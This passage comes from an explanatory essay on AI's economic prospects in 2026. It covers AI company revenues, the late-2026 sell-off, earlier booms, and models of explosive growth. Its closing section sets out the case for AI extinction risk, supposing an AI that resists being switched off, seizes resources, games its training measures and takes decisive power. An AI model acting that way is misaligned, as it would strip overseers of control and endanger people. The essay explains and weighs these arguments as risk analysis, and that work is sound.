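But price competition has begun. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or under 4% of its sales. Some large customers, including AT&T, are moving more of their work to open models. So far the evidence supports a weaker version of Baker's claim, in which customers use cheap models for routine work but still pay high prices for the hardest tasks. It is unknown whether those tasks are worth trillions a year.

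Growth has slowed at both companies since mid-2026. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to documents that Fortune (2026) described in August. It rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. But growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by 35 in a year, which no company that size could sustain. Even 47% a quarter would multiply it by 4.7, which is slightly faster than the growth Bernstein and Cummings say the hyperscalers need over the next year.

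OpenAI's slowdown is more serious. Its annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) was over $40 billion in mid-2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that it was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Some of the trouble is specific to OpenAI. Early users disliked its newest model, and it has been losing customers to Google and Anthropic. Companies also calculate annualised revenue in different ways, and some extrapolate from a single day.

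The slowdown affects only part of the industry. Janus Henderson reports that cloud revenue grew by 82% at Alphabet, 37% at Amazon and 39% at Microsoft, all faster than before. Janus Henderson is an asset manager, so it has an interest in optimism. Some cloud revenue also comes from AI companies spending their investors' money.

Losses have changed even faster than sales. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, more than five times as much as Amazon lost per dollar in 1999. Anthropic then made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue, in the third. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares.

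Anthropic's revenue would still have to grow enormously to justify its share price. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. In early December the shares were worth roughly $2.2 trillion, more than twice that valuation. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic would need something like $800 billion to $1 trillion a year by 2030, or 12 to 15 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

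### How the financing could spread the losses

If AI companies had all paid for their data centres out of their own profits, overbuilding would hurt their shareholders and few others. Alphabet comes close, since advertising can pay for most of its AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fund theirs, and much of their money has come from Nvidia and some of the hyperscalers, which also sell them chips and computing.

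Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, and the start-up spends it renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company records $10 billion of sales and owns part of a growing business. If the start-up fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a customer, and has empty data centres to fill.

AI companies' spending commitments are large compared with the revenue that has to cover them. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. According to Forlini, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, though it still has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At the 2026 rate, the $130 billion would last almost three years.

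Debt adds to the danger because lenders expect repayment whether or not a data centre makes money. Bernstein and Cummings note that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far largely avoided borrowing and sold shares instead. Companies that do borrow may have to pay more interest. Peck points out that Bernstein and Cummings's estimates of the revenue needed assume little change in the cost of raising money, although interest rates are rising.

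The danger varies widely between companies. Microsoft could write off a bad data centre and carry on, whereas CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, depends on a few big customers continuing to pay. A crash could also hurt people with no direct connection to AI. Bernstein and Cummings point out that AI investment has been supporting economic growth, and that Americans whose shares have risen have been spending more.

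### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia's shares reached record highs on 6 October. Both then fell for six weeks as investors worried about whether AI spending would pay off.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. It priced them at $83, and trading opened at $111.50. By the close, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion and had raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering. The total later passed $93 billion, an increase of about 15%, which is the proportion of extra shares that banks running an offering can usually sell.

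The sell-off was worst the next day. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia fell 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and Anthropic 8.5%, to $88.91. The Nasdaq ended its worst week since 2020. Since 6 October, Nvidia had lost 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Nvidia had just announced quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time.

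On Monday 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang, and its shares jumped 33% in a day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (2026) that the S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion it had lost. In *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026), Troise called the week Wall Street's strongest in more than a year. Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008.

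The recovery continued into December. Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reported that on 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia about 34% below its own. After news that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Nvidia lost 7.8% and the Nasdaq 2.4% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297, one point lower than a week earlier.

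Several causes had nothing to do with how much money AI will make. One man's return to work does not really change a company's value by a third, so part of Nvidia's fall must have reflected uncertainty about its leadership, or panic. Regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounts, voters had backed bans on new data centres, and interest rates were rising.

The fall on 4 December is better evidence for a bubble, because disappointing revenue set it off. Even then, investors distinguished between companies. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, while CoreWeave dropped 12%. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat and still 45% above their offer price. Investors had become less confident about AI profits in general, but only the profits themselves can show whether October's prices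 were too high or December's were too low.

### What earlier booms left behind

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* argues that AI differs from previous technology bubbles because its capabilities are proven and its leading companies have substantial revenue. Both points are true, but railways also had proven capabilities and paying passengers. Mark Zandi of the ratings company Moody's observes in *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026) that internet investors were right about the technology's potential, but many still lost a lot of money.

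Britain had a second, larger railway mania in the 1840s. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Companies nevertheless built about 6,200 miles of the lines Parliament had approved at the height of the mania, which is equal to more than half the length of today's British network. Passengers used these lines for generations.

In the dot-com boom, investors mostly lost money on shares. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Many companies left almost nothing behind, although Amazon survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price.

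The telecoms boom of the same years is closer to the AI build-out, because companies borrowed heavily to install physical equipment. They justified the spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. WorldCom, one of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, and by most estimates less than a tenth of the new optical fibre was in use. Later owners bought fibre cheaply and used it to carry video and cloud services.

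AI data centres are in use, whereas that fibre stood idle. Anthropic pays a premium to get computing capacity at short notice, and Nvidia reports more demand than it can easily meet. The doubt is about who ultimately pays, since AI companies cover part of their computing bills with investors' money.

If demand did collapse, chips would not stay useful for as long as railway track or optical fibre. A railway embankment can last more than a century. Optical fibre can last for decades, and its owners can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. A chip that sits unused for five years loses most of its value. The buildings, power lines and cooling systems would still be useful, and so would the trained models, at least until better ones replaced them.

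### How prices can crash without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, explains how shares in a new technology can soar and then collapse even though investors behave rationally throughout.

First, uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value. Suppose a company will pay $1 a share next year, the payment will grow at a steady rate forever, and the discount rate is 10%. The share is worth 1 / (0.10 − growth). With growth of 5%, that is $20. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The share is worth $12.50 in the first case and $50 in the second, so a fair price is the average, $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but the price is 56% higher because very fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. If investors later learn that growth will be 5%, the price drops by 36% even though nothing has gone wrong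 with the company.

The second part concerns risk. While a technology is small, investors can hold a little of it among many other investments, so its failure would barely affect them. As it spreads, its performance becomes tied to that of the whole economy. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they demand a higher return. In the same example, with growth of 5%, raising the discount rate from 10% to 12% cuts the price from $20 to about $14. The technology's success therefore causes the crash. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000.

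Technologies that fail early never reach the second stage, and people forget them. Those that transform the economy have a memorable boom and crash, so the history of successful technologies appears to be a series of manias.

Some features of the 2026 market fit this account. The ten largest American companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, and eight of them are technology companies, so an ordinary saver with an index fund now carries a great deal of AI risk. But almost any rise and fall in prices could fit the theory, because nobody can observe how uncertain investors were or what return they demanded. The theory also assumes that investors judged the odds about right on average. Some may have done so while others bought because prices were going up, and nobody can tell from a share price how many did each.

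## The argument that AI will transform work and daily life

The fall in AI shares does not settle how much AI will change work and daily life. Some people who expect a transformation claim much more than others.

The mildest claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Economists use the term for technologies that spread through nearly every industry, keep improving, and prompt the businesses that adopt them to innovate. A stronger claim is mass replacement, in which machines take over most of the work people are now paid to do. The strongest is explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous record, so a recovery from a disaster would not count. The world economy has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years,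 whereas growth of 30% a year would double it in less than three.

More than a billion people use AI, which is good evidence that it is a general-purpose technology but much weaker evidence that it will replace workers en masse. Spreadsheets are also widely used, and companies still employ accountants. Even mass replacement would not necessarily bring explosive growth. Suppose AI did half of all work but cost only 10% less than the workers it replaced. Businesses would save 5% of their wage bill, and the economy would make a one-time gain of about 3%. The US economy normally grows that much in a year and a half, and tens of millions of Americans would have lost their jobs.

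Explosive growth would almost certainly involve mass replacement of human workers, because output could hardly grow by 30% a year while it depended on a workforce that grows by about 1% a year. The reverse inference, from mass replacement to explosive growth, is less certain.

### A low estimate from tasks and savings

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate earlier that year. His model of the economy is complicated, but, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out, it leads to a very simple equation:

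productivity gain = share of output from tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's work. He expected businesses to find AI worth using for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. In early experiments, AI had cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving on each task was about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%.

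That 0.7% is the total for the whole decade. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post named after Acemoglu's paper, says that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible, but Acemoglu's figure works out to a tenth of that per year. He then lowered his estimate to less than 0.55% over the decade, because tasks with no objective measure of success should be harder for AI to learn.

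Surveys suggest that adoption has already exceeded Acemoglu's assumptions. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2025) found that American workers were using generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours by August 2025, whereas Acemoglu had expected AI to affect 4.6% of work after ten years. The workers reported saving time equal to 1.6% of all hours worked. Multiplying that by labour's share of costs gives a productivity gain of about 0.9% in under three years, more than Acemoglu predicted for the whole decade. But workers may overestimate the time they save, and they may not use it to produce more.

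The table shows the equation's results for different inputs. The first row uses Acemoglu's numbers, and the other rows use invented numbers to show how much each assumption matters.

| Case | Work AI could help with | Share of that adopted in ten years | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Faster adoption | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
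| More capable AI | 50% | 50% | 40% | 5.7% | 0.6 points |
| AI in nearly everything | 80% | 80% | 60% | 22% | 2 points |

Many published estimates are close to the third row. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and another of 0.4 to 1.3 points from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Aghion and Bunel mainly dispute the numbers Acemoglu put into the equation. A gain of one point a year would be roughly what computers and the internet added in their best decade.

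Even the last row would only double normal US growth. The equation cannot produce explosive growth with any realistic inputs, because it treats AI as a single round of cost savings. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in one sentence, although a mild speed-up in research could double the growth rate of productivity. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise think the logic of replacing one task after another no longer holds once AI does research.

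### How growth could become explosive

A company can use its profits to buy more machines, but not to create more people. In most models of growth, this is why rich economies grow steadily instead of faster and faster.

For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Growth sped up over the centuries until about 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, more output could again lead to more workers, because companies could buy chips to run the AI.

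Erdil and Besiroglu express the condition for acceleration with a short equation:

output = technology × (machines and AI workers)^β.

The exponent β describes what happens when an economy doubles its machines and AI workers without improving its technology. If β is 1, output doubles too. Doubling research also improves technology, though by less than double, because good ideas get harder to find. US data suggest that doubling research eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Growth accelerates if

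β + 0.32 > 1.

With β at 1, doubling everything multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Reinvesting that output then buys 2.5 times as many machines, AI workers and experiments, and the next round brings an even larger increase. With β at 0.5, doubling everything multiplies output by only about 1.8, so each round adds less than the one before. Growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this threshold easy to meet, since a second factory with the same equipment and staff should produce about as much as the first.

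If AI workers were cheap enough, explosive growth might not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, their model gives growth above 30% in any economy that invests at least a fifth of its output, as many do. This result depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, a digital worker costs $150,000 and growth would not be explosive at those prices. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate $150,000 would fall to about $9,400 in a decade.

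The calculation also leaves out robots and assumes software as capable as a person. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not, but warned against high confidence in that estimate.

Newer work concentrates on AI research, which AI companies are already automating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this larger workforce then builds better AI systems.

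Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of its software's efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes twice as much research, it will take as long as the last one, and progress will be steady. If it takes only 1.4 times as much, the doubled workforce will finish in about 70% of the time. A first doubling that took twelve months would be followed by others taking 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Mathematically, the doublings become infinitely fast after about three and a half years, although physical limits would stop them before then. If each doubling instead takes four times as much research as the last, it will take twice as long, and progress dwindles.

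AI could speed up its own development by improving its software, designing better chips, and earning money to pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, improvements in chip technology about 65%, and chip production about 80%. These figures are the judgments of a research group that studies rapid AI progress.

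*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Progress in each field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields is enough to make growth explosive within six years.

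The six-year figure is much less certain than the condition. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and adding researchers does not add chips. They would also interfere with one another's work. A million researchers can make progress faster than a thousand only if they can divide the work into a million useful pieces. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models implausibly assume they always can. The author still thinks automated research would probably bring a technological explosion, but finds the usual evidence for it weaker.

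Growiec and Prettner expect a lower limit on growth. They think that once machines do all the essential work, output could grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which they estimate would grow 20–30% a year. That is roughly ten times the normal rate of economic growth, but it never becomes infinite.

### Why slow steps could hold growth back

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, whereas factory workers now produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to rise with everyone else's or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive. As goods from productive industries get cheaper, people spend more of their income on services whose productivity has not improved, such as concerts, teaching and care. These services then hold back growth in the whole economy.

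Computers are the best evidence for this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who observes that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone in 1970 who knew this was coming might well have expected most workers to become obsolete. Instead, the US economy kept growing by about 2% a year.

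Jones calls the slow steps "weak links" because they limit what the whole process can achieve. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, broke up in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal, and better engines would not have saved it. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer if nothing else improved.

Erdil and Besiroglu modeled how large the effect could be. In their model, machines do some tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the rest. The rise in output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, within the range they consider plausible, output is multiplied by 1/f² when the share of tasks that need people falls from 1 to f. One factor of 1/f comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, and the other from the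 automated tasks no longer being scarce.

| Tasks that still need people | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times |
| 75% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 25% | 16 times |
| 10% | 100 times |

Automating half of all tasks over fifty years would add less than 3% a year to output. Automating the next 40% would multiply output a further 25 times. Most of the gain therefore comes late in the process of automation, and AI could do a great many jobs before growth looked unusual. A hundredfold increase in output would count as explosive growth only if it took less than about 17 years. It would also require an enormous number of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-level workers.

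Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied the idea to American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate that machines have been getting better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from giving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and had only used better machines for the same ones, private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. A weakness of the estimate is that the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

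In one simulation of the future, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth accelerates so slowly that it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

So the leading version of the objection still allows for explosive growth, but later. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario is 13% in 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

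Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve every task in the same way, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment, and no separate loop in which AI improves AI. It relies on more than forty years of data, almost all from before the recent progress in AI. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Davidson and colleagues built one and found that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

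The dispute is therefore largely about which tasks will stay slow, and for how long. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of scientific research, where computers can invert a matrix very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI is already getting better at such choices in one field, AI research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended problems, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts.

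AI experiments run on computers, so they are unusually easy to speed up. Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on how much of the research it can do, how well it does that part, and how much the remaining steps limit overall progress. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would still take seven years. Shortening it further would require changing how trials work.

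Governments could create weak links on purpose, for example by requiring a human doctor or lawyer to approve an AI's decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that held back would give up so much wealth and military power. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took both abroad, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans. AI may be easier to control, because a large data centre is harder to hide than the plans for a spinning machine.

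### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the history of how people adopt inventions. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. Much like the RAND review, they separate new methods from the products built on them, and both from people's decisions to use those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster progress at one does not remove the limits at the others.

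Forecasters who expect AI to transform work and daily life use factory electrification as their model. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The redesign took new buildings, new skills and a generation of managers willing to start again.

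The essay appeared in April 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation with the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will determine the pace of change. They also want to find ways around bottlenecks, for example by testing drugs partly in computer simulations, rather than end the discussion once they have identified one.

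They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that it is close. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. The newer *TasteVal* result points the other way, but it tested only the choice of experiments, which a fixed program ran. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, concedes that self-improving AI could be a break with the past that his framework does not cover. Even then, he argues, no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

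One reply is that adopting AI requires less rebuilding than adopting electricity did. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections AI runs on, and an AI agent can use the same software as the person it replaces. AI can also help businesses reorganise, for instance by rewriting their old computer systems. This argument is good for office work but weaker for construction or nursing, and weaker where the obstacle is a law, a professional body or a customer who wants to deal with a person.

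A few thousand researchers at a handful of AI companies could automate their own work while the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly. Decades of slow adoption would therefore limit the economic benefits of a research explosion much more than they would limit the explosion itself.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually outperform people at everything they can do. If it does, he thinks no jobs will be left for humans. He suggests that companies can automate almost any task by paying to record people doing it and training AI on the recordings. He may be right about what AI will be able to do, but employment also depends on price. Machines could beat people at every task and still be too scarce to do all of them, and some customers would pay extra for a human teacher or musician.

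### What had changed by December 2026

On 25 November 2026 the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth to an annual rate of 4.3%, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is about twice the usual pace. The revision reflected consumer spending and business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. But building a data centre adds to output even if the centre is never put to good use.

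The biggest technology companies are spending roughly $370 billion more on AI than in 2025, an increase equal to a little over 1% of US output. Foreign-made chips and sites abroad do not count towards that output, so if half the increase went on them, the rest would, on a rough calculation, add about half a percentage point to growth. Data centres add to growth only when spending on them rises, so they would add nothing in 2027 if companies spent exactly as much as in 2026.

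The effect of AI as a tool should show up in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the past two years, so there is no sign of explosive growth. A smaller effect would be hard to detect. Soft Machines describes an upturn in US productivity from 2023. Part of it came from oil and gas and from technology companies, but productivity also rose in service industries that use technology without developing it, as one would expect if AI were starting to help.

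Workers are getting a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with AI on a mass scale would lower the share, but it had been falling gradually for decades before ChatGPT. This measure of income also includes the money companies set aside as their equipment wears out, which grows when they buy expensive chips that last only a few years. Part of the fall could come from building AI rather than using it.

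If AI were replacing people, junior office workers would be among the first affected, because they do the routine tasks that AI does well. In the evidence that Karger and colleagues review, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was no stronger at firms that had adopted AI. That counts against AI as the main cause, unless firms were hiring less in anticipation of AI. Wages in the exposed industries have not fallen either.

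Call centres offer clearer evidence. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association said that the country's call centres and outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. If chatbots are causing the decline, they have so far shrunk the industry slowly, even though it seemed easy to automate.

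Medicine shows the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft reported that its AI system was right on 83% of very difficult simulated cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference works. Real patients are harder to question than simulated ones, and a correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it. The effect in actual use has been more modest. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut scan-reading work by 44%. General-purpose technologies usually spread this way, and here the same clinics did the same job better and with less labour.

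For most people, daily life has changed less than office work. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) writes in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* that AI is "still a rounding error in everyday life". People use it as a better search engine or to make amusing pictures, but it has barely changed family, food, transport or entertainment. Lambert still thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century.

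Driverless cars are the most visible exception. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week in American cities and, by the company's analysis, have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction.

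## The argument that AI could cause human extinction

The usual argument that AI could cause extinction begins with the same forecast as the argument for explosive growth, that companies will build AI able to outperform people at nearly everything. The whole argument has five premises:

1. Somebody builds AI far more capable than people.
2. This AI acts on goals of its own.
3. Its goals differ from ours in ways that training does not fix.
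4. It gains decisive power over humanity.
5. Humans do not survive this.

If the loss of power is permanent, the first four are enough for an existential catastrophe. Only the fifth makes it extinction.

"Goals of its own" means only that the AI steers towards certain outcomes, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. It doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. Growiec and Prettner explain that such a system might still come into conflict with people, because it can reach almost any open-ended goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. An AI whose only aim was to prove as many theorems as possible would have a reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from switching it off.

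Making an AI more intelligent would not necessarily improve its goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it got smarter.

The third premise is that training can give an AI goals its developers did not intend. Developers cannot write down everything people value, so they train AI on something they can measure, such as people's ratings of its answers. Trying hard to improve a measure tends to make it a less reliable guide to what it stands for, as when a school raises its exam results by teaching only what is on the exam. An AI could also learn to pursue something that only happened to accompany high scores in training, and people might not notice until its circumstances changed. Researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the task of making an AI's goals match what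 people intend.

An AI in control could kill people without hating them. Amadori and colleagues describe one that covers the Earth with data centres and power plants until too little is left for human life. Growiec and Prettner add that extinction might come long after the takeover, for instance when the AI gains some new capability.

People could also use AI to kill on purpose, for example by engineering a disease. This route does not need the second and third premises, because the AI does what its user wants. Misuse adds to the total risk. If loss of control had a 5% chance of causing extinction and misuse an independent 1%, the combined risk would be just under 6%. But a disease would have to reach even the most isolated communities to kill everyone, so misuse is much more likely to cause a terrible disaster than extinction.

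### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the loss-of-control argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, accurately represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or business strategy. He then estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

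Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. The last two columns show how that result changes if one probability shifts by ten percentage points and the rest stay the same.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running total | Final total, 10 points lower | Final total, 10 points higher |
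|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
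| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Changing one premise's probability by ten percentage points makes little difference to the total, but small changes in the same direction compound. Adding ten points to each of the first five premises raises the total from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own high and low values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

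The first two premises look much more likely to be true in 2026 than they did in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Treating both as certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives an overall estimate of 9.9%. But the probability of the third premise should probably rise too. Carlsmith gave it only 40%, noting that fifty years is a long time in which to learn how to build safe systems. If powerful AI arrives decades early, researchers will have had much less time. Raising the third premise to 60% as well brings the overall estimate to about 15%.

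### How multiplying can mislead

Carlsmith regards his total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also excludes misuse of AI.

Dividing an argument into many steps can also artificially lower the final probability, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%. If an author splits each premise in two and readers give 90% to all twelve, the total falls to 28% for the same argument. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". When people judge a later premise, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, existing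 safeguards have failed badly, so the next step towards disaster should seem more likely than it does today.

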